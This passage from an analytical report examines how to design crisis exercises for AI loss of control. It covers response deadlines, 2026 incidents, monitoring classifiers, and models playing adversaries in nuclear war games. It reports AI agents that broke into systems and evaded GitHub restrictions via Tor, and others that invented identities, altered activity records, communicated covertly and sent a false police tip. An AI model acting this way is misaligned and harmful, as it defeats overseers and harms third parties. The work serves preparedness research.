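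A system might also wait for months until defenders were distracted, or change pace once they noticed it, but the evidence for this is thinner. When someone challenged the agent that invented identities to get its code accepted, it edited its earlier activity and considered a new identity. That was a change of method rather than pace, and no known incident from 2026 shows an AI deliberately waiting for months.

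### When a decision comes too late

Human decisions can prevent the worst outcome only if

time to detect + time to attribute + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible spread

The count starts with the system's first harmful action, even if nobody notices it for weeks. Some steps can overlap, and players can skip attribution if they choose a measure that works no matter who is responsible. Eurasia Review's article on losing control proposes a similar condition for military AI, but adds the time needed to confirm that an intervention worked, which this report includes in the time to act.

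The article also warns against relying on average response times. Suppose an organisation stops a runaway system in one hour nine times out of ten, and in 40 hours the tenth time. Its average response time of 4.9 hours is well within a 12-hour deadline, but it misses that deadline one time in ten.

A threat that doubles at a steady rate makes the cost of delay easy to calculate. If it doubles every *d* hours and nobody checks it, then after *t* hours it has grown by a factor of

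2^(*t*/*d*)

A 24-hour response leaves time for four doublings if the threat doubles every six hours, so it grows 16-fold. If it doubles weekly, it grows only 1.1-fold. The last column of the table assumes that the threat starts with 10 copies and that defenders can no longer reverse its spread once there are 100,000:

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 hours | Growth in one week | Time from 10 to 100,000 |
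|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 16-fold | About 270 million-fold | 80 hours |
| 1 day | 2-fold | 128-fold | 13 days |
| 5.1 days (smallpox in Dark Winter's projection) | 1.15-fold | 2.6-fold | 68 days |
| 1 week | 1.1-fold | 2-fold | 93 days |

The system would run out of suitable computers before it reached 270 million, but the players would have lost long before that. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn took place a week after the first, and a round in the AI Futures Project's games can cover several months. Organisers who put a week between turns are therefore assuming a slow threat, perhaps without realising it.

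All the doubling times for AI are invented, and the incidents of 2026 give little basis for choosing one. Harm also may not depend on the number of copies, since a single agent in control of a power station could do more damage than thousands on home computers.

Even a well-measured growth rate could mislead players, because an AI system, unlike a pathogen, could respond to being investigated by spreading faster. Suppose a system starts with 10 copies, the number doubles every week, and defenders discover them after eight weeks, when there are 2,560. At that rate, the defenders have 37 days before the number reaches 100,000. If the system notices the investigation and the number starts doubling every six hours, they have 32 hours.

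### How long people took in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes tests in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July 2026. On the last morning, security staff received an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

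The people acted quickly once they noticed, but up to three days had passed by then. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact. The agent's use of Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the code it was attacking, also helped to reveal it. One agent had left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, and after the runs ended AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

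The Australian government heard about a different incident much more slowly. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. In Australia it was already early on 19 June. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

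| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | To 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff first read the email | To 11 September | 35½ hours |
| The agency takes the portal offline | To 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI had emailed an address for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email in a daily sweep on a Friday afternoon and started checking the claim on Monday. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday and disconnected the portal that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September, nine days after the email, but this didn't delay the response because the portal had already been offline for four days.

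OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or kept its access, so the agent was probably not spreading during those 88 days. But anyone else who found the flaw during the delay could have exploited it.

Anthropic's cases follow a similar pattern. The company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff stopped all hacking tests that day, identified three break-ins the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

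In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour before the package registry's automatic defences removed it. The package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen there to get further into the company's infrastructure. People at Anthropic could have limited the damage sooner only by watching the test as it happened.

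On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases, including a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July while working through example tasks on web pages. The police spam filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, from the Japanese site ITmedia, reports that the company told the police on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks.

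| Incident | From first action to noticing | From noticing to stopping | From noticing to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Up to 3 days | Within an hour | By the time it published its report |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Roughly 3 months for the earliest | Same day | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | No sign of continuing access | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 days | Date not public | 10 days |

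In all four cases, noticing the problem took longer than what followed. OpenAI's public list of incidents, which had 19 entries in mid-October, also suggests slow detection. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that most of them happened in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

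These delays depend partly on how the companies looked for incidents. A review that starts in late July can only find an April incident three months late. Closer monitoring should shorten the delays, and an OpenAI incident from 6 October was on the public list within ten days. But an incident that nobody has noticed yet isn't on any list, however long it has lasted.

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the security company Manifold counted 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclosure. That median is a poor guide to how fast people can stop an agent, because a company may contain an incident within hours and then spend weeks writing it up.

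### Slow institutions or fast machines

One could conclude from these cases that slow human institutions are the main constraint. In the Medicare breach, no agent acted too fast for the people pursuing it. OpenAI took at least a month to send an email, and a weekend passed before the recipients began checking it. Dan Lahav heads Irregular, which ran the tests behind several break-ins. He blamed human error and time pressure, and told Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that his staff had solved the problem "during the same day". Lahav has an interest in describing the problem as simple, but Anthropic also blames a misconfiguration. On this view, governments would gain more from staffed inboxes and clear reporting duties than from plans for a machine that acts in seconds.

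The table of doubling times supports this view only for slow threats. A threat that doubles weekly takes 93 days to grow from 10 copies to 100,000, so the 88-day response in the Medicare case would just meet the deadline, and a five-day response would leave a wide margin. If the threat doubles every six hours, the deadline is 80 hours, and five days is too long. AISI responded about three days after the first action, which would have met that deadline with only a few hours to spare.

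People also noticed so late partly because AI systems are so fast and numerous. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and Anthropic went through 141,006 runs to find its first three break-ins. No staff could read that many as they happened, so the monitoring has to be largely automatic. More people would help with the email to Canberra.

Some of the delay has a purpose, because companies check before they report to avoid sending governments hunting for attacks that never happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A preliminary warning causes little disruption when the recipient can respond with a minor precaution, such as taking a statistics portal offline, but much more if the only available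 response is a national shutdown.

### Deciding before the alarm

Laws can set deadlines for telling the authorities. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. A threat that doubles every six hours grows about 4,000-fold in 72 hours, and the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Fischer and Presta add that no breakout so far has clearly been serious enough to count under these laws. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify affected parties, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

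Governments can also decide in advance who may act. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made him unreachable. Local health officers in the United States can isolate an infectious patient without federal approval. A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). This power would make decisions faster, but the department could not have used it on the Medicare agent before hearing of the breach.

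Delegation works best when the person who sees the problem can also stop it, as at AISI. The Eurasia Review article recommends that this person have direct access to the controls and a rehearsed recovery procedure. The order to stop must reach every process acting on the system's behalf. Operators should also practise working without the AI, because someone who knows that a hospital can't function without it will hesitate to switch it off.

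If a system can do its damage within minutes, only an automatic measure will be fast enough. After its July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into permitted and suspect ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier checks for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have caught AISI's agents, which had permission to use the internet and did not try to break out of their test environment.

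Many organisations can't respond automatically. PTI's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026) reports a survey of Indian companies by the software firm ServiceNow, in which 51 per cent could detect odd behaviour by AI agents in real time, but 67 per cent could not act on it automatically. ServiceNow sells tools for this, so it benefits from alarming results.

Nuclear planners have argued for decades about a similar remedy. Under launch on warning, a country fires its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Supporters argue that missiles in silos may not survive if the president waits, and that an enemy who expects an immediate reply is less likely to attack. Critics answer that nobody can recall a launched missile and that warnings can be false, as in 1979 and 1980. They add that submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the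 president can wait and still retaliate.

The critics' first argument is weaker against stopping an AI system. If a classifier wrongly ends a test, staff lose some work and restart it. The single alarm in the earlier example gives 111 false alarms for each real one, so an automatic stop that reliably prevents the harm is worthwhile if a missed case does more than 111 times as much harm as a false stop. That threshold is easy to meet when a false stop only ends one test run. It is much harder to meet for an automatic shutdown of a national power network, because patients could die before the power is restored. An opponent could also set off the alarm deliberately to shut the network down.

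The argument about submarines suggests another remedy. Defenders can build ways to respond that still work after a delay, such as offline backups or a power switch that no computer controls. Players then lose less by waiting for confirmation, which reduces the need for drastic automatic measures.

Defenders can create a delay like a missile's flight time. Suppose a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up one terabyte. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that rate, copying takes about 22 hours, which is long enough to wake someone and make a decision. But the limit would hardly slow an agent that attacks other companies from inside the data centre, because its commands need very little data.

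### Clocks that players cannot see

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises compress a crisis into two hours. Girven, whose team had run them 52 times with nine scenarios, lists the ability to act quickly among the needs that came up in one scenario. An exercise played in turns tests that ability poorly if the scenario pauses while the players talk.

Organisers could keep fictional time running while players discuss. If each real minute counts as 12 fictional ones, a two-hour session covers a day, and a threat that doubles every six fictional hours doubles every half-hour of play. If players debate for an hour, the threat quadruples. If it doubled only weekly, the same session would show almost no change, and an observant player would conclude that there was no hurry.

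The white cell secretly draws a doubling time before play, so the players don't know the pace in advance. At the end of each meeting, the players choose whether to meet again in six hours, a day or a week. Frequent meetings tire their staff and take them away from other work. Red may change the pace once, if it notices what the players are doing. The players can estimate the pace by counting infected machines twice, but the second count may be higher only because their searches have improved. Hubei's Covid cases similarly jumped when the province changed its definition of a case.

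If the draw produces a system that finishes within minutes, the players cannot make decisions while it acts, so they have to make them before the first inject. Each team could write standing orders that say who may disconnect what, on what evidence, and when that authority expires. The white cell would then apply the orders without consulting the players, first to a real escape and then to a false alarm, and bring the players back to deal with both results. A team that had ordered a shutdown at the first alarm would have to explain to the hospitals why it had disconnected them over a false alarm.

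Organisers can't use an exercise to discover how fast a future AI system will act, but they can measure how fast their own side responds. The Eurasia Review article recommends timing how long it takes to withdraw an AI system's authority everywhere it operates. An agency could also send a clearly marked test notice to its public security inbox on a Friday afternoon, as Services Australia could have done before September, and record when it reaches someone who can take a system offline.

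## Who plays the AI and who judges its moves

When the white cell applies a team's standing orders to an escaping AI, someone has to decide what the AI does next and whether that action succeeds. Organisers can script the AI's actions or have a person or a language model play the part. They can also leave the AI out as an actor and track only how advanced the technology has become.

| How the exercise represents the AI | What players can learn | What the choice rules out |
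|---|---|---|
| Scripted events | Who decides, and what information they lack | Finding out whether a countermeasure would have worked |
| A human player | How their plans hold up when someone works around them | Moves that would not occur to a person, and the pace and numbers of software |
| A language model | The same, with faster replies and many more repeats | Telling the model's own tendencies from the effect of its instructions, unless organisers vary both |
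| A track of technical progress | How states and companies compete before a crisis | Trying to contain a system that responds |

Robot Insurgency used a script, and the AI Futures Project gives the part to a person.

### Two designs without an AI player

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, wrote a script for three tabletop exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials in each country played cabinet ministers over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded and publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competing model appeared with the same abilities, few safety constraints and open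 weights, so anyone could download and run it.

The second turn took away the ministers' influence over the problem, however they had used it. Even if the ministers had persuaded FlowGPT's developer to cut off suspicious users, the criminals could now move to the other model. The organisers had in effect scripted one adaptation. The adaptation was realistic, but they had to choose it before they knew what the players would try.

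Officials could still learn about their own side. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They depended on the developer's account of the model's risks, which might be biased, and they had no overall review of how exposed their infrastructure was. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted. Ministers would probably face the same problems in many other AI crises. But a script can't show whether restricting the model would have stopped the attacks. The attackers were also human criminals, so nobody practised against an AI that chose its own actions.

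Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, has no AI player either. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart of which advances depend on which others. The most advanced technology on the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The facilitator works out the results after all the teams have committed to their choices.

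Across the games, companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments reacted slowly. Players repeatedly stole one another's models or research secrets, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

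This last result is striking because many of the players worked on AI or were training to do so. It suggests that competition can override players' sincere concern, at least in a game with victory conditions. But Intelligence Rising can't teach anyone how to contain an AI, because the facilitator decides how safe the finished system is and no player responds for it when the others try to shut it down.

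### A person in the part

A human player can respond, but has to imagine being something no human has been. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw that even human roles can be hard to play. Their players, mostly from Europe and North America, were more comfortable playing Western governments than Chinese ones, and the facilitators doubted that the more confident portrayals were more accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Someone in the room could at least correct a player who got a president wrong, but nobody knows enough about how a future AI would behave to correct the person playing it.

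A person also can't act as a thousand agents at once, so organisers can let Red give a general order, such as "search every hospital network in the country", and leave the adjudicator to decide what the search finds. The AI then follows Red's plan, but its ability depends mostly on the adjudicator's rulings.

Schelling gave the best-known reason for having a person play the adversary anyway. In a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length, he wrote that no amount of rigour or imagination allows a person "to draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He called this an impossibility theorem. Another player can surprise analysts in ways they can't surprise themselves. He thought games also had other benefits, such as motivating people and letting them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, though analysts could in principle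 reach the same insights without a game.

Schelling was therefore arguing for games. But the same remark can look like an argument against them when the opponent is more capable than anyone at the table, because the human playing Red will not think of a move that no human would think of.

The strength of this objection depends on how likely each player is to think of a given attack. If 20 knowledgeable players consider the problem independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of thinking of the attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. If each player's chance is 0.1 per cent, the group's chance is about 2 per cent. If no human could think of the attack, adding players doesn't help.

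The objection rules out listing everything a more capable AI might do. It also limits what a Blue victory can show, since Blue may have won only because the person playing Red missed something. But when Red wins, it exposes a weakness that a cleverer opponent could probably also find. So far, many of the AI moves that surprised people were ones a person could have thought of, such as the improvised message board that OpenAI's agents used to get around their isolation in July 2026.

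### Gaming moves that nobody can predict

Even when adjudicators can't foresee an AI's plan, they may be able to say what it can't do. A club chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but knows that a bishop can move only diagonally. A model needs chips and electricity to run, and copying a terabyte through a slow connection takes hours however clever the system is. An adjudicator can confidently reject moves that ignore these limits.

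Physical limits are less useful for judging hacking and persuasion, where a more capable system might gain the most. Nobody knows the upper limit of either. A physical limit can also mislead if the adjudicator has missed a way around it, such as a second connection that the data centre's managers have forgotten.

The white cell could also grant Red some successes without explaining them. Before play, it could give Red two cards, each of which makes one defence fail. Blue would learn that the defence had failed but not how. Intelligence Rising does something similar by letting teams act in secret and having the facilitator resolve those actions privately. Teams that had neglected security often discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen their work.

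With the cards, the organisers don't have to invent an attack that no human would think of, but they still have to decide how many cards Red gets. Players may also feel cheated when a sound defence fails for no stated reason. Both problems are smaller if the organisers test every combination. If Blue's plan depends on six measures and Red can defeat any two, there are 15 pairs to try, and a small staff could work through them in a few days. They would learn which failures the plan can survive without having to estimate how likely an AI is to cause them.

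Exercises can also rehearse recovery rather than prevention. They start after the AI has got in, and players have to restore backups, replace stolen passwords and run hospitals by hand. Players can practise most of this without knowing how the attack worked. But if a copy of the AI is still active, it can attack the backups too, and someone again has to decide what it does. This kind of exercise also doesn't suit a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

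### ChatGPT as Russia

A language model might at least suggest moves that the people in the room would not think of. It can also play the same crisis hundreds of times without tiring. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University asked whether a language model could make a believable opponent. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced a Russia played by an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT.

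In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort dropped anchor in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game covered about 24 hours in five turns. Each turn, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation, and then make a single national decision. The model's instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest in Russia.

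When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés recognised the pattern from real Russian behaviour. They disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted to keep pushing, while others feared a defeat in the media.

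Specialists on Russia who had not played found the model too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately, whereas they expected a Kremlin that sometimes treats escalation as a game of chicken. Wolfe says the likely causes are that the penalty encouraged caution and that models learn from a broad range of texts, which pulls them towards measured, consensus answers. Some moves also seemed to have no purpose, such as a proposal for an environmental conference on the Arctic, which the model apparently made because a complete package needed some diplomacy.

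The test found real strengths and faults because the institute could ask people who knew Russia. If the same model had played an escaped AI, AI researchers could have told the organisers whether its moves were technically possible, but nobody could have told them whether such an AI would behave that way.

### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

Other researchers have removed the human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one for each model against a copy of itself. Every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

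The paper contains several similar percentages, which are easy to confuse:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| At least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons | All 21 games |
| Both sides did so | 95 per cent of games |
| At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons | 95 per cent of games |
| At least one side reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes | 76 per cent of games |
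| A model reached all-out strategic nuclear war | Three times |

Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out attacks. The other two came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a campaign of tactical strikes. Some of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

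No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may make concessions hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules of the game rewarded aggression. Whichever side took the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats of strategic strikes counted fully only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. One scenario included a statement to the players that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The models could see who gained territory each turn, though not the numbers behind the options.

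League and Dawson made a similar argument in War on the Rocks in September 2026. They had language models play two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, and let the models set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The states avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the states again avoided war, without demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

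League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's character, may cause escalation. But they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, because it set no goal and allowed free moves instead of a menu, and they acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered. Four versions of the game, with and without a goal and with and without a menu, could separate the two effects. Running each version 50 times with a model from each of three companies would take 600 games, which is realistic for software.

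Payne's results suggest that both the game and the model affect escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The two sets of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline alone may not explain the difference. Models also differed within a single scenario, about an alliance under pressure. Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in it, but when GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

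Repeated runs alone won't reveal a model's bias, so researchers have to compare the model with something outside it. League and Dawson liken the bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, where weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer. Organisers who use a language model to play the AI should therefore at least use models from more than one company and vary the instructions. The George Mason model had a penalty for escalation and never made a nuclear threat, while Payne's models gained territory by escalating and nearly always used nuclear weapons. The models and scenarios also differed, and it would be unwise to treat either result as a measure of how dangerous language models are.

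### Playing a president and acting as an agent

Payne's games are even weaker evidence about what a model would do when acting for itself, because the instructions supplied each model's country, enemy, personality and reasons to fight. One of the two leaders was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", and models playing him described their unpredictability as a useful tool. Playing such a leader convincingly shows skill at playing a role. Payne did find that each model kept a recognisable style whichever leader it played, so the assigned role doesn't explain all of its behaviour. But that style may not carry over to work other than playing leaders.

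An AI agent in a real crisis would also be in a different situation from the models in Payne's games, where nothing happened to a model if its country lost. The agent would have a task from its operators, tools that change real systems and perhaps a shutdown to avoid.

Evidence about ability carries over better. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it acted more aggressively than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. An adjudicator could reasonably conclude that such a model can build trust and then exploit it. These results don't show whether it would do so to avoid a shutdown. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence on that sort of behaviour because the agents were carrying out tasks of their own.

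A model may also confuse games with reality, as when Claude models broke into real systems while reasoning, perhaps conveniently, that they were in a simulation. If a model can treat a real crisis as a game, its behaviour in games is more relevant, although the direction of the effect is hard to guess.

Organisers could avoid role-play by giving a model a real task and real tools on an isolated network, and letting the players try to stop it. This would show how the model acts rather than how it plays a character. But OpenAI's agents were meant to be on an isolated network when they attacked Hugging Face, so such a test needs much stronger safeguards than a meeting of ministers can provide.

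### Judging moves without past cases

Whoever plays the AI, an adjudicator has to decide whether its moves succeed. With no past loss of control as a guide, the adjudicator relies on beliefs about AI, and small differences in those beliefs can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose Blue's plan works only if five separate measures all hold. If the adjudicator gives each measure a 90 per cent chance, the whole plan will succeed 59 per cent of the time, but at 70 per cent each it will succeed only 17 per cent of the time. Either adjudicator would seem moderate to the players, who see only one ruling at a time.

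In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators made many rulings on the spot, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, and these rulings affect what people learn from the game. The facilitators report that games tended to end better when states cooperated, or when players paused development before AI reached human level. Because the facilitators decided what followed from a pause, this result partly reflects what they already believed, though it may well be true of the real world too. The finding that no team delayed deployment is firmer, because the players made that choice themselves.

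Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they say they pushed its stories in particular directions. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. The game also gave small companies almost no role, although start-ups were producing some of the best systems.

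One of their assumptions, the pace of technological progress, did get tested. In 2019 they made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to show players that progress might be faster than the players expected. By 2024 they thought the game's pace had been more accurate than their own forecasts, which is a reason to be modest about both the game's assumptions and the forecasts.

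Nuclear games had the same problem, since nobody could check them against a past nuclear war between states. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND built rival games about the Cold War. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. In one session of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied both. The mathematicians had tried to remove human judgement by turning politics into numbers, but their colleagues thought that judgement was still there, hidden in the choice of variables.

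The article attributes the social scientists' restraint to the realism of their game, which made players feel responsible for their actions. Participants who had called in print for bold policies became cautious once they had to make the decisions. The explanation is plausible, but the two games also had different players and rules, so the cause is no easier to isolate than in League and Dawson's three tests.

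Nuclear organisers nevertheless had more evidence to check against. They knew what the weapons did from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and many test explosions. They also had the crises over Berlin and Cuba, though none had ended in nuclear war. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) compared the decisions and the escalation of violence in three RAND gaming experiments with those in real crises.

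The Cold War also suited the format. *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007) points out that the two main adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so the control team could make up the other states' actions without distorting much. In an exercise with a scripted AI, however, the control team makes up the main opponent's actions.

In a game between human teams, the players can also prove the organisers wrong. In a recollection preserved by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a participant in early crisis games had expected it to be easy to push the teams to the brink of nuclear war. The participant's first game was designed to study Strategic Air Command's headquarters, because the organisers believed the fighting would soon become nuclear. After many games, almost nothing had happened there. The organisers' belief failed because it depended on decisions the teams were free to make.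 If it had been about whether a weapon would work, the umpires would have applied it in every game and never found out that it was wrong.

More of an AI exercise depends on rulings of that second kind, such as whether a shutdown reached every copy or whether a monitor noticed an intrusion. Adjudicators can now support the smaller rulings by citing the incidents of 2026, in which agents communicated secretly and altered their activity records, but they still have no incident to cite for a system that has spread beyond anyone's control.

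Organisers can at least find out how much the result depended on one person's beliefs. Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, warned that free-form games don't lend themselves to rigorous comparison with one another, because too much changes between them. But organisers could compare rulings on the same game by recording every move and later asking several adjudicators who disagree about AI to rule separately. Where their rulings match, players can take the result more seriously. If only one in three thinks the shutdown worked, players should hear this in the debrief, before they recommend a shutdown to their ministries.
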